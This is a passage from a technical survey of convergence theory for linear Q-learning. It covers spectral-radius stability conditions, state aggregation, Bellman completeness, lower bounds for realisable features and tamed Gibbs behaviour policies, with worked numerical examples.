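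Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested the algorithm on a version of Baird's star with seven states, two actions and 14 features. They set all rewards to zero and let the behaviour policy choose either action with equal probability, so the condition holds for γ up to about 0.7. With a constant step size of 0.01, the weights went to zero at γ = 0.7 and also at 0.9, where the condition no longer holds, but diverged at 0.97. In a further test at γ = 0.7 with random rewards, step sizes proportional to 1/kᶻ gave errors that fell roughly as 1/kᶻ for z between 0.4 and 1, as the theorem predicts.

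The 14 star features in this experiment can represent every Q-function on the 14 state-action pairs, as a table can. The drift condition depends on the features only through the set of functions they can represent, so it gives the same result for both. At γ = 0.97, however, Q-learning converges with the table but diverges with the star features. Any condition that depends only on the set of functions, the data and γ must therefore either exclude the table at that discount factor or admit a case that diverges. So loose inequalities are not the only reason the drift condition is strict. A better condition must account for how an update at one pair changes the estimates at the others.

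### Bounding products of matrices

Lee and Lim do this by working directly with the weights. For a step size α and a deterministic policy π, let B_π = I + αA_π, with A_π as in the previous section. When the targets follow π, one averaged update multiplies the error by B_π. By the switching identity, every averaged update of Q-learning multiplies the error by some weighted average of these matrices. The condition is that their joint spectral radius ρ is less than 1, where ρ is the limit, as k grows, of the k-th root of the largest norm among all products of k of the matrices, in any order and with repeats.

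A single matrix B_π may still lengthen some vectors, so the Euclidean distance to θ⋆ need not shrink at every step. Lee and Lim use a norm, due to earlier work on switched systems, that already takes future growth into account. Choose β between ρ and 1 and define

p(x)² = Σ β^(−2ℓ) max ‖B_πℓ ⋯ B_π1 x‖², summing over ℓ = 0, 1, 2, …

where the maximum runs over all sequences of ℓ policies and the term for ℓ = 0 is ‖x‖². The sum is finite because long products shrink faster than β^ℓ. Now replace x by B_πx. A product of length ℓ applied to B_πx is a product of length ℓ + 1 applied to x, so each term is at most β² times the next term in the original sum. Hence p(B_πx) ≤ βp(x) for every π. This extends to weighted averages of the matrices, because the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms.

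Each step of the averaged algorithm therefore shrinks the distance between any two weight vectors, measured by p, by the factor β. So the projected Bellman equation has exactly one solution, and the averaged algorithm converges to it geometrically from any initial weight vector.

For a table, Φ is the identity and B_π = I − αD + αγDPΠ^π. If α is at most 1, no entry is negative, and the row for the pair (s,a) sums to

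1 − αd(s,a) + αγd(s,a) = 1 − αd(s,a)(1 − γ)

The maximum norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values, so every B_π has maximum norm at most 1 − αd_min(1 − γ). Because the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, ρ is below 1 for every γ < 1 and any number of actions. The condition fails for the diverging star, since ρ < 1 would make the mean path converge.

Nothing that passed the earlier test is lost. The drift calculation works for each policy separately and gives xᵀA_πx ≤ −(κ/2)‖x‖², so

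‖B_πx‖² ≤ (1 − κα + α²‖A_π‖²)‖x‖²

and for small enough α every B_π shortens every vector. Lim and Lee's row condition also leads to ρ < 1 with small steps if it holds for all deterministic policies. In that case the results below supply the rate that their convergence theorem lacked.

### The error bound with noise

The theorem for the actual algorithm, with a constant step size, assumes independent samples from a fixed distribution d that gives every state-action pair positive probability. Lee and Lim say that an existing argument would extend the result to a single trajectory, but they do not carry out the extension. Their theorem covers less than the 2019 one in this respect, but it does not require d to be a stationary distribution.

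The switching complicates the proof. In a linear system with a fixed matrix, noise from different steps is uncorrelated, so the squared effects add up. Here the noise at one step affects the weights, which affect the policies and the matrices that later multiply that noise, so the cross terms need not vanish. Lee and Lim therefore compare the true error with a reference system that has the same noise but always uses the matrix of one fixed policy, which makes the noise easy to bound. The noise cancels in the difference between the two systems, leaving only the mismatch between their matrices, and products of the B matrices control how far that mismatch can grow.

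To find how the noise floor depends on α, they first show that stability at one step size implies stability at all smaller ones. If ρ < 1 at the step size α₁, then for a smaller α the matrix B_π is a weighted average of the identity and the matrix for α₁, with weight α/α₁ on the latter. The norm p built for α₁ therefore shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − cα, where c does not depend on α. Assuming for the moment that the weights stay in a fixed box, the bound is

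E‖θ_k − θ⋆‖ ≤ K(1 − cα/2)ᵏ‖x₀‖ + αγK²Lk(1 − cα/2)^(k−1)‖x₀‖ + C√α

Here x₀ is the initial error, K limits how much products of the matrices can grow before they shrink, L measures how much the matrices differ between policies, and C includes the size of the box. The middle term comes from the comparison with the reference system. It peaks at roughly 0.74γK²L‖x₀‖/c after about 2/(cα) updates and then decays. The floor of order √α is no worse than the floors of order α elsewhere, because this bound is on the distance, not its square.

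The assumption about the box is awkward, since boundedness is much of what one would like to prove. Lee and Lim remove it for small steps. The variance of the noise is at most σ₀² + σ₁²‖x‖², so noise can grow only as fast as the error. Let m_k be the largest expected squared error up to step k. The comparison argument gives

m_k ≤ C₀‖x₀‖² + C₁α(σ₀² + σ₁²m_k)

with new constants C₀ and C₁. If α ≤ 1/(2C₁σ₁²), the term with m_k on the right is at most half of m_k, and solving for m_k gives a limit that holds for all time:

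m_k ≤ 2C₀‖x₀‖² + 2C₁ασ₀²

When this limit replaces the box, the earlier bound holds again, with a floor of order √α. The floor now includes the initial error, so a bad starting point permanently weakens the guarantee, even though its direct effect on the weights dies out.

This guarantee requires a very small step size α. C₁ contains a term in 1/c³, so when c is small the permitted α can shrink as c³. In the tabular case, c is essentially d_min(1 − γ), so going from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 divides c by ten and, if the other constants stay about the same, divides the permitted step size by a thousand. For the tabular case alone, Chen and Maguluri's direct analysis in the maximum norm gives a far more usable result.

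### Convergence when the radius exceeds 1

The condition ρ < 1 is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. In the one-state example above with features 1 and −2, the multiplier larger in magnitude is −1.304, so ρ = 1.304, yet the algorithm converges because that multiplier applies at most once.

The problem in that example is the step size. With step size α, the multipliers are 1 − 0.67α and 1 − 2.56α, which both lie between −1 and 1 when α is below 0.78. The condition then holds, so the theorem covers the example.

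Smaller steps do not always help. Take two states, each leading back to itself whatever the action. The features of the two actions are 1 and 2 in the first state and −1 and −2 in the second, each pair receives a quarter of the updates, and γ = 0.9. For positive θ the greedy actions have features 2 and −1, and for negative θ they have features 1 and −2. In both cases the slope of g is

0.9 × 0.75 × 3 − 2.5 = −0.475

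so g is a straight line with a negative slope, and for small steps the averaged algorithm converges for any rewards. But the list of deterministic policies also contains the one that picks the features 2 and −2. Its slope is 0.9 × 0.75 × 4 − 2.5 = +0.2, which makes ρ at least 1 + 0.2α at every step size. No weight makes that policy strictly greedy, and the condition fails because of it all the same.

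### Checking the conditions from data

Neither condition involves the rewards, so a user could in principle test a set of features before any learning. Testing the drift condition also doesn't require a model, because a trajectory from the behaviour policy supplies the states and the actions taken, and the features of the other actions are known. Both expectations can therefore be estimated by averaging over the data.

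The inequality is hard to verify because it must hold for every θ. A single violating θ shows that the condition fails, but confirming that it holds requires finding the largest value of E[max (φᵀθ)²] among all θ with E[(φᵀθ)²] = 1. This means maximising a convex function, which can have many local peaks, so a search that finds no violation may have missed one. Replacing the largest square with the sum of squares over actions turns the test into an ordinary eigenvalue calculation, which is reliable apart from sampling error, but the resulting condition is even stricter. Under a uniform behaviour policy, it can hold only if γ² is below 1/|A|, whatever the features.

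For the product condition, each matrix can also come from data, since

A_π = γE[φ(s,a)φ(s′,π(s′))ᵀ] − E[φ(s,a)φ(s,a)ᵀ]

and the average needs only observed transitions. The number of policies is the obstacle. Lee and Lim work through an example with three states, two actions and three features, where γ is about 0.8 and α = 0.9. There are eight matrices, with Euclidean norms between 0.897 and 0.968, so ρ is at most 0.968. With 20 states and four actions there would be about 10¹² matrices. Even for a pair of matrices, the radius is hard to compute or approximate, as John Tsitsiklis and Vincent Blondel showed in 1997. In practice one looks for a norm in which every B_π is below 1, as in the three-state example, and failing to find one proves nothing.

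A user who has confirmed a condition still needs to choose a step size. Choosing it from the 2019 bound requires κ and the mixing time, and choosing it from the 2026 bound without the box requires c, K, L and σ₁. None of these is usually known in advance. The simple test γ² < p at least avoids the search over weights and policies, because the user chooses the behaviour policy and so knows p. However, at γ = 0.99 the test fails for every policy with two or more actions to choose from.

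## What the features must be able to represent

A user who cannot lower the discount factor γ can instead choose features that average over groups of state-action pairs. With these features, linear Q-learning converges for every γ below 1, even if they cannot represent Q⋆ well.

Most other assumptions in the literature concern what the features can represent. The strongest, a linear decision process, requires rewards and transition probabilities to be linear in the features. Bellman completeness requires that applying F to a representable function gives another representable function. Realisability requires only that the features can represent Q⋆. Each assumption implies the next. None of the three guarantees that the unmodified algorithm converges, and under realisability alone, no algorithm can learn efficiently in the worst case.

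### Fitting by averages

State aggregation, called binning above, gives each group of state-action pairs one feature, equal to 1 inside the group and 0 outside, so all pairs in a group share one estimate. The least-squares fit sets that estimate to a weighted average of the group's targets. If two target vectors differ by at most ε in every entry, their group averages also differ by at most ε, so the projection Π never increases distances in the maximum norm. Since F multiplies distances in that norm by at most γ < 1, ΠF does too, and the projected Bellman equation has exactly one solution.

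In matrix terms, every row of Π has non-negative entries that add up to 1. The two-state example with features 1 and 2 lacks this property. Under equal sampling, the second row of its projection is (0.4, 0.8), which adds up to 1.2, and this overshoot made refitting diverge.

Incremental updates keep the contraction too. If group G receives a share d_G of the updates, the mean update of its weight is

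g_G(θ) = d_G [ average of F(Φθ) over G − θ_G ]

This is the table update with groups in place of state-action pairs. For α up to 1, an averaged step multiplies the maximum-norm distance to the solution by at most 1 − αd_G(1 − γ), where G is the rarest group. Chen and Maguluri's finite-time bounds for contractions then apply, and each group receives at least as much data as any single pair in it.

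To bound the error of the limit, split Q⋆ − Φθ⋆ into Q⋆ − ΠQ⋆ and ΠF(Q⋆) − ΠF(Φθ⋆). The second part is at most γ times the whole, so

‖Q⋆ − Φθ⋆‖∞ ≤ ‖Q⋆ − ΠQ⋆‖∞ / (1 − γ)

A corridor of four states shows what this can cost. The actions "left" and "right" move the agent by one state, except that "left" in state 1 and "right" in state 4 leave it where it is. Only "right" in state 4 pays a reward, which is 1. With γ = 0.9, the true values of "right" are 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. Now group states 1 and 2, and states 3 and 4, with a separate weight for each action, and let all eight pairs receive equal shares of the updates. Let x and y be the weights of "right" in the lower and upper group. The solution satisfies

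y = ½(0.9y) + ½(1 + 0.9y), which gives y = 5

x = ½(0.9x) + ½(0.9y), which gives x = 4.09

The weights for "left" are 3.68 and 4.09. "Right" has the higher estimate in both groups, so the greedy policy is optimal, but the estimates are only about half the true values. The best fit to Q⋆ would be off by at most 0.5. The bound multiplies this by 10 to give 5, which is exactly the error in state 4, so the bound can be tight.

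The estimates are low because the upper group shares one weight for "right", which gives the same value as if "right" earned a reward of 1 on half of all future steps. But the agent actually moves to state 4 and then receives 1 at every step. If state 4 supplies 90 per cent of the group's updates for "right", y rises to 9. The sampling distribution therefore changes the limit but cannot cause divergence.

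The sequence of groups is generally not a Markov chain, because the next group depends on where the agent is within the current one. Kara (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, shows that linear Q-learning with such features still converges even when the underlying states are not Markov, provided that long-run averages converge in a suitable sense. Aggregation behaves well because the fit is an average. In reviewing earlier work, Kara attributes this good behaviour to orthonormal features, which is not quite right. In the example with a single feature that takes the values 1 and 2, dividing those values by a constant makes the feature orthonormal, but the weight still diverges.

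### Averaging with infinitely many weights

*Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2026) extends averaging to a continuum of weights θ(ℓ), one for each point ℓ of a compact space. Reconstruction turns the weights into a Q-function by integrating θ(ℓ) at each state-action pair z against non-negative features φ(z,ℓ) whose total is at most 1. Compression turns a Q-function back into weights by averaging it around each ℓ, using a kernel κ(ℓ,z) between 0 and 1 for the relevance of pair z. Neither operation expands the maximum norm, so reconstructing, applying F and then compressing is a contraction with factor γ. The earlier error bound also holds here, with Π replaced by compression followed by reconstruction.

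After a transition from z to s′ with reward r, the simpler of Wang's two algorithms updates every weight:

θ(ℓ) ← θ(ℓ) + α κ(ℓ,z) [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − θ(ℓ) ]

In the last term, ordinary linear Q-learning would subtract the current estimate at z instead of the individual weight. The two are the same for group indicators, but with other features the difference can decide whether the algorithm converges. For example, if we divide the shared features of Baird's star by 3, they are non-negative and add up to 1 in every state, so each estimate is an average of weights. Ordinary Q-learning still diverges on the star, so averaging in the features is not enough and the fit has to average too. Wang's update converges there if κ equals the features.

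The finite-time theorem covers a single trajectory whose distribution approaches its steady state at a uniform geometric rate. It also requires bounded rewards, continuous transitions, a kernel that varies smoothly with ℓ, and a positive lower bound c on the average relevance of the data to each weight. With steps α/(n + n₀), a large enough offset n₀ and α above 1/(c(1 − γ)), the largest error over all weights falls as n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, with high probability for all large n at once. For J weights, the leading term grows as √(log J). For a continuum of weights, the number of small balls needed to cover the space replaces J.

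Wang applies this to the last layer of a frozen neural network, where the relevant count is the number of distinct response patterns, not the number of neurons. The constants are still so large that at γ = 0.99 and c = 0.01, the noise term takes more than 10²¹ updates to fall below 1, even if the data mix in one step. A second version divides by the average relevance, estimated from the data, which removes the slowdown that c causes along the mean path.

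### Bellman completeness and linear decision processes

Features are Bellman complete if for every weight vector θ there is a weight vector θ′ with F(Φθ) = Φθ′. The projection then changes nothing, so exact refitting is ordinary value iteration. Completeness implies realisability, because applying F repeatedly to the zero function produces only representable functions, and their limit is Q⋆.

In a linear decision process, the rewards and the transition probabilities are both linear in the features:

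R(s,a) = Σ φ_i(s,a) w_i and P(s′|s,a) = Σ φ_i(s,a) μ_i(s′)

The sums run over the features, and the learner knows φ but neither w nor μ. Substituting both into the Bellman operator gives, for any function Q,

(FQ)(s,a) = Σ φ_i(s,a) [ w_i + γ Σ μ_i(s′) max Q(s′,a′) ]

where the inner sum runs over next states. The bracket does not depend on s or a, so it is a weight, and F(Q) is representable. This holds even if Q is not, which is more than completeness asks.

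A feature can be complete even when the transition probabilities are not linear in it. One example has two states, each with a single action that leads back to the same state. The feature and the reward both equal 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. The Bellman operator turns the weight θ into 1 + γθ, so the feature is complete. If the transition probabilities were linear in the feature, those from state 2 would be twice those from state 1, which is impossible because both sets must add up to 1.

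Neither property prevents the incremental update from diverging. The Q-learning version of Baird's star is a linear decision process, yet linear Q-learning diverges on it at γ = 0.99. Its eight shared features add up to 3 in every state, so setting each μ_i to 1/3 at state 7 makes the solid action lead there with probability 1. Each dashed action has its own feature, whose μ_i spreads the probability evenly over the six outer states. The rewards are all zero, so they are also linear in the features.

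### Whose guarantees these are

The finite-time guarantees under these assumptions are mostly for least-squares methods, and most cover undiscounted episodes of H steps, with separate weights for each step. Least-squares value iteration starts at the last step, where it fits the rewards by regression. It then works backward, fitting the reward plus the largest estimated value at the next state at each earlier step. Completeness ensures that the average target is linear in the features, so the fit differs from it only because of noise. If every fit is within ε of its average target everywhere, the errors add up to at most Hε.

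For such accuracy, an agent must collect data in all feature directions. In linear decision processes, LSVI-UCB does this by adding an exploration bonus to each estimate. The bonus is large where past data leave φ(s,a)ᵀθ uncertain. Before each episode, the algorithm refits its estimates for all steps, then acts greedily. Its regret over T steps, the total reward lost compared with the optimal policy, grows at most as √(m³H³T), ignoring logarithms, where m is the number of features. The average loss per episode therefore falls below ε after about m³H⁴/ε² episodes, which is ten million for m = H = 10 and ε = 1.

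Completeness alone does not guarantee that the features can represent targets that include the bonus, because the bonus is not linear in the features. In the problem with two self-loops, a bonus of 1 in state 1 raises only that state's target, and no multiple of the feature matches the resulting targets. Earlier algorithms for complete features therefore searched for the most optimistic weights consistent with the data. These algorithms need only polynomially many samples, but the search is a non-convex optimisation problem.

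Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions*, instead constructed bonuses that the Bellman operator maps to linear functions. The number of samples and the running time of their method grow as Hm|A|/ε raised to a power proportional to |A|, the number of actions. This is polynomial when the number of actions is fixed, but quickly becomes impractical as actions are added. They left open whether the exponent must depend on |A|. For deterministic transitions, *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) gives a method that handles large action sets.

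A simulator that returns a transition from any requested state-action pair removes the need to explore. *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features* (2019) gives a method that uses such a simulator to find an ε-optimal policy for a discounted problem with linear transitions. The method needs about m/(ε²(1 − γ)³) samples, and the paper proves that no method can use fewer, up to logarithmic factors. For m = 100, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, that is about 10⁸ samples. Although the method is called Q-learning, it does not apply the plain update to a trajectory.

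Completeness does help one incremental method. It removes the approximation term from Chen and colleagues' bound for held and clipped targets.

### Realisable features and two kinds of failure

Kara's review also states that Q-learning finds Q⋆ exactly whenever the features can represent it, because ΠF then coincides with F. That reasoning requires completeness, whereas realisability guarantees only that ΠF and F agree at Q⋆. In the earlier one-state example with features 1 and 2 and rewards −0.8 and 0.2, F maps the zero function to (−0.8, 0.2), which is not a multiple of (1, 2), so completeness fails. The mean path in that example moves away from the correct weight. If the behaviour policy depends on the weights, realisable features can also give two stable solutions.

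When Q-learning fails on realisable features, another algorithm may still succeed. Take the diverging two-state chain, with features 1 and 2, no rewards and γ = 0.9. A single transition from state 1 tells us that

θ = 0 + 0.9 × 2θ

and the only solution is θ = 0. Q-learning uses the same transition to push the weight away from zero. Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, describe how this idea extends to every problem with fixed-length episodes, deterministic rewards and transitions, and a realisable Q⋆. Each run either rules out at least one dimension of candidate weights or finds none left to rule out, so m runs are enough. The chain is an easy problem, and divergence on it is a defect of the algorithm.

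A small change to the chain makes the problem itself unsolvable. In an example from Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020), in *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting*, state A leads to state B without reward, and B leads back to itself with an unknown reward r per step. The features are γ in A and 1 in B, so the weight r/(1 − γ) represents the true values exactly. All the data come from A. The equation is now

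γθ = 0 + γθ

and every weight satisfies it. Q-learning finds a temporal-difference error of zero every time and stays at its starting weight. No other method could do better, because the data are the same for every r. At γ = 0.99 and with rewards between 0 and 1, the value of B could be anything from 0 to 100.

The data are good by the usual standard for regression, since the average squared feature is γ². If the learner observed noisy values of A, it could estimate θ and predict the value of B. But it observes only a reward and a next state whose value is unknown. Amortila and colleagues extend the example to control by adding a second action in A that leads to a state with its own unknown reward. The learner then cannot tell which action is better, even with infinite data.

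### How a small error grows over H steps

With a finite horizon H, infinite data would be enough, but the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with H. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved this for a fixed data set in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, even when the features can represent the Q-function of every policy.

The problem has H levels, each with b = m/2 ordinary states and one special state. In an ordinary state, action 1 leads to the next level's special state, and action 2 leads to the next level's copy of the same ordinary state. A special state leads only to the next level's special state.

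Each pair of an ordinary state and an action has its own feature, as in a table. The special state has the value 1/√b in each of the b features for action 1, and 0 in the others. If action 1 is worth v in every ordinary state, a linear function must make the special state worth b × v/√b = √b × v.

On the last level, an ordinary state gives a random reward of +1 or −1, with a small mean r₀. The special state there gives a reward of √b r₀, as the features require. One level up, action 1 in an ordinary state leads to that special state, so that action is worth √b r₀, and the special state on the same level has to be worth b r₀. Later rewards supply √b r₀ of this value, and Wang and colleagues set the immediate reward to the difference, b r₀ − √b r₀. Repeating this up to the first level makes the first special state worth b^(H/2) r₀.

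The data contain equal shares of all ordinary state-action pairs and none of the special states. The rewards in the data are all zero before the last level, so only the random rewards on the last level give evidence about r₀. Under any policy, the first special state is worth 0 if r₀ = 0 and 1 if r₀ = b^(−H/2). Estimating this value with an error below ½ requires distinguishing the two cases, which, like telling a fair coin from one with bias r₀, takes on the order of 1/r₀² samples. Any method therefore needs about (m/2)ᴴ samples, or 10¹⁰ for 20 features and 10 steps.

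The data have the best feature coverage possible for vectors of length at most 1, since the features' average squared component in every direction is 1/m, but they do not cover all the states. The problem has only (m/2 + 1)H states, and a single visit to the first special state would reveal whether r₀ is zero. The result is therefore consistent with the convergence of a table that keeps updating every state-action pair, but it rules out guarantees that depend only on the number of features, the horizon and feature coverage. Wang and colleagues also prove an exponential bound for data from a fixed policy, under a weaker form of realisability.

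Polynomially many samples are enough to evaluate a policy if the features are complete for that policy. Otherwise, the data have to resemble what the policy would generate. A bound for least-squares evaluation contains a product of factors, one for each of the H steps. Each factor measures how much more weight a step of the policy can put on a feature direction than the data do. Over 50 steps, factors of 1.1 multiply to 117, while factors of 2 multiply to about 10¹⁵.

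### When the agent can choose its data

Realisability is not enough even for an agent that collects its own data and can visit the special states. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved an exponential lower bound on the number of samples needed by agents with a simulator. In m dimensions there are exponentially many unit vectors that are nearly orthogonal to one another. Each action has one of these vectors as its features, and θ⋆ is the vector of one secret action, so that action has a higher value than the others. Its advantage is exponentially small on the last level, where the only random rewards occur. The advantage grows towards the start of the episode, where the choice of action matters.

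The proof needs exponentially many actions, so efficient planning might still have been possible with fewer. A year later, Weisz, Szepesvári and György largely ruled this out with a lower bound for action sets whose size is only polynomial in m and H. For a fixed number of actions, their planner TensorPlan needs polynomially many queries if the optimal state values V⋆ are linear in the features. If Q⋆ is linear in the features instead, they proved this only for deterministic transitions.

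A clear gap between the best action and the rest makes the problem tractable for an agent with a simulator, but not for one that must start every episode from the beginning. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) constructs a problem in which every action except the hidden best one ends the episode with probability at least 1/4. The agent learns about the best action only by trying it or by surviving to the last step, and the chance of surviving 100 steps without choosing it is below 10⁻¹². With m features, the number of actions grows as e^(m/128), so a problem with a million actions needs nearly 1,800 features. We can therefore conclude little from the result about problems with few actions or few features.

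In the table, Ω(x) stands for at least a constant times x.

| Result | Data | Horizon | The features represent | Other conditions | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortila and colleagues, 2020 | fixed data set | discounted | Q⋆ | good feature coverage | no number is enough |
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | fixed data set | H steps | Q-function of every policy | best feature coverage, two actions | Ω((m/2)^H) |
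| Weisz and colleagues, 2020 | simulator | H steps | Q⋆ | exponentially many actions | the smaller of e^Ω(m) and Ω(2^H) |
| Weisz and colleagues, 2020 | simulator | discounted | Q⋆ | exponentially many actions | e^Ω(m) |
| Weisz and colleagues, 2021 | simulator | H steps | Q⋆, V⋆, or both at reachable states | at least the smaller of m^(1/4) and H^(1/2) actions | 2^Ω(k), where k is that smaller number |
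| Wang and colleagues, 2021 | whole episodes | H steps | Q⋆ | exponentially many actions, constant gap | the smaller of 2^Ω(m) and 2^Ω(H) |

These results are worst cases over all problems that satisfy the stated conditions, and modest extra assumptions can change them. If the features represent both Q⋆ and V⋆ at every state, including unreachable ones, polynomially many samples suffice for any number of actions. Computation can remain hard even when polynomially many samples suffice. Golowich and Moitra note that if the only assumption is that Q⋆ is linear in the features, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn near-optimal policies unless NP = RP, which most complexity theorists think is false.

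Zanette and colleagues assume that linear features approximate Q⋆ well, estimate values only at a set of anchor points, and predict every other value as a weighted average of those estimates. The averaging keeps errors from growing from one step to the next, so the number of samples needed is polynomial in the horizon and the number of anchor points. The number of anchor points can be large, however. If all the feature vectors have the same length, none is an average of the others, so every one has to be an anchor point.

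## Behaviour policies that follow the current weights: bounded but not always convergent

An agent usually chooses its actions from its current estimates, so its data change as it learns. Most of the convergence theorems described so far for unmodified linear Q-learning instead assume a fixed behaviour policy and strict conditions on the features or the discount factor. If the behaviour policy stays close to greedy for the current weights, the weights remain bounded without those conditions. The agent may still converge to a poor policy or keep switching between policies.

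### The tamed Gibbs policy

Under an ε-greedy policy, the mean update jumps whenever the greedy action changes. A Gibbs (softmax) policy is smoother because it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(κφ(s,a)ᵀθ), where κ is the inverse temperature. But doubling the weights doubles the gaps between the action-value estimates, so when the weights are large, the policy switches almost as abruptly as a greedy one.

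Meyn therefore divides the inverse temperature by the size of the weights. With uniform exploration, the resulting tamed Gibbs policy is

π_θ(a|s) = ε/|A| + (1 − ε) exp(κ_θ φ(s,a)ᵀθ) / Σ exp(κ_θ φ(s,b)ᵀθ)

κ_θ = κ₀ / max(1, ‖θ‖)

where the sum runs over all actions b. Once ‖θ‖ exceeds 1, only the direction of the weights matters, and making them all ten times larger leaves the policy unchanged. Liu and colleagues show that the action probabilities for two weight vectors θ and θ̄ differ by at most

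C‖θ − θ̄‖ / (1 + ‖θ‖ + ‖θ̄‖)

for some constant C. The denominator matters because the mean update multiplies the data distribution by an error that grows with the weights. For the product to change gradually, the distribution has to become less sensitive as the weights grow.

The policy also stays close to greedy in value. Apart from the exploration, the average estimated value of the actions it picks is at most log|A|/κ_θ below the maximum. With two actions and κ₀ = 100, this bound is 0.7 per cent of ‖θ‖ for large weights.

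### Why near-greedy data keep the weights bounded

In the earlier example, a state has two actions that lead back to it, with features 1 and 2, and γ = 0.9. With equal sampling, the slope of the mean update for positive weights was +0.2, so a large weight grew without limit. For positive weights, action 2 has the higher estimated value, so an ε-greedy agent takes it with probability 1 − ε/2. The slope then becomes −0.4 + 0.6ε, which is negative for every ε below 2/3.

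The same thing happens with any features. Let q(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀθ be the estimate for the action taken, and let E denote an average over the steady state of the behaviour policy for θ. The rewards contribute to θᵀg(θ) only in proportion to ‖θ‖, while the rest grows as ‖θ‖². For large weights the sign therefore depends on

γE[q(s,a)V_θ(s′)] − E[q(s,a)²]

If the next action's estimate stood in place of the maximum V_θ(s′), the on-policy inequality would make this negative. An ε-greedy agent takes the maximising action at least a fraction 1 − ε of the time, so E[q²] is at least (1 − ε)E[V_θ²]. In steady state s′ has the same distribution as s, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

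γE[q(s,a)V_θ(s′)] ≤ γE[q(s,a)²] / √(1 − ε)

The expression is therefore negative whenever ε < 1 − γ². The tamed Gibbs policy adds an error of at most γ log|A|/(κ₀√ω) times E[q²], where ω is the smallest eigenvalue of E[φφᵀ] over all θ. If κ₀ is large enough, this error is too small to stop the expression from being negative.

Meyn's proof splits the terms differently and requires

ε < (1 − γ)² / ((1 − γ)² + γ²)

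This limit is 0.012 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0001 at γ = 0.99, whereas the argument above allows 0.19 and 0.02. For any ε below the limit and any sufficiently large κ₀, Meyn's theorem guarantees that, with probability one, the weights eventually stay within a ball whose radius does not depend on where they started. Under the same conditions, the projected Bellman equation, with the true maximum in the target, has at least one solution, by the same Brouwer argument as for De Farias and Van Roy's smoothed version. The theorem assumes finite state and action spaces, suitably decaying step sizes, and an exploration policy that by itself mixes and covers all feature directions.

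Exploring too rarely also weakens the guarantee. If the agent reaches some state only after N exploratory actions in a row, that state's share of the data can be of order εᴺ. This can make ω tiny, and the theorem then requires a much larger κ₀ and gives a much looser bound on the weights.

### How fast the weights enter the bounded region

For their rate, Liu and colleagues assume a single trajectory, and that an agent choosing its actions uniformly at random could reach every state from every other without a fixed period. The constant ε has to be small enough, and κ₀ and the offset t₀ in the step size α/(t + t₀)ᶻ large enough. For z = 1 the theorem gives the bound quoted in the opening section, with a starting-point term that decays as a power of t. For z between 1/2 and 1, after some finite time,

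E‖θ_t‖² ≤ B₄ exp( −B₅α(t + t₀)^(1−z) / (1 − z) ) ‖θ₀‖² + B₆

The difference can be large. If B₂α and B₅α both equal 0.01 and we ignore t₀ and the prefactors, the starting-point term after 10⁸ updates is 83 per cent of its original size for z = 1 and 2 per cent for z = 0.75.

The proof is hard mainly because the data distribution shifts as fast as the weights, so the usual mixing argument does not apply directly. Liu and colleagues compare the real trajectory with an imaginary one that branches off one mixing time τ earlier and keeps the policy fixed from then on. The imaginary trajectory is close to its steady state by the end, so the usual argument applies to it. Over the same τ steps, the real weights move by at most a constant times ατ(1 + ‖θ‖). The denominator in the smoothness bound cancels the factor 1 + ‖θ‖, so the policy changes only by an amount of order ατ, however large the weights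 are. Without that denominator, the error would grow as ‖θ‖³ and could exceed the inward drift, which grows as ‖θ‖². Earlier proofs avoided this problem by projecting the weights onto a ball or by letting the policy change much more slowly than the weights.

What remains is a recursion of the form

E‖θ_{t+1}‖² ≤ (1 − cα_t) E‖θ_t‖² + C′α_t

The last term in this bound is of order α_t, the same as the contraction, so the two balance at the constant C′/c. This constant comes from the rewards, which can push the weights away from zero at any step size. In a bound around a solution, the last term would be of order α_t², up to logarithms, and the noise floor would vanish as the steps decay.

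The bound can also be very large. In a problem with two states, two actions, γ = 0.75, and features and rewards of size at most 1, no true value exceeds 4. Even if the drift constant in the proof were as large as 0.1, the bound would allow weights with a root-mean-square length of about 1,500.

Individual runs can be unbounded even when their average is bounded. In *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) describe a process that shrinks a little at each step but, with probability 1/n at step n, jumps up by n^(1/4). Its average never exceeds 1, yet with probability one it passes n^(1/4) infinitely often. Linear Q-learning cannot jump like this, because one update moves the weights by at most a constant times α_t(1 + ‖θ‖). For linearly independent features and steps decaying as 1/tᶻ with z between 2/3 and 1, Liu, Xie and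 Zhang prove that in almost every run the distance from the weights to a fixed ball falls faster than t^(−ζ), for any positive ζ below 3z/4 − 1/2. With steps slightly smaller than 1/t, a high-probability bound holds for all times at once, but the ball does not shrink in either result.

Liu and colleagues' bound for a table goes to zero because Q⋆ remains the solution as the policy changes, and each step still moves the table towards Q⋆ on average. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) also shows convergence to Q⋆ under policies that change smoothly with the table. In its experiments, less exploration slowed learning but improved the final policy. The theory does not cover ε-greedy policies because they are not smooth, but learning still converged with ε = 0.1. It did not converge with a purely greedy policy.

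### Why Baird's star is not a contradiction

Despite its title, *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2* is consistent with divergence on Baird's star. Its theorem requires a small ε, and the star's fixed behaviour policy corresponds to ε = 1.

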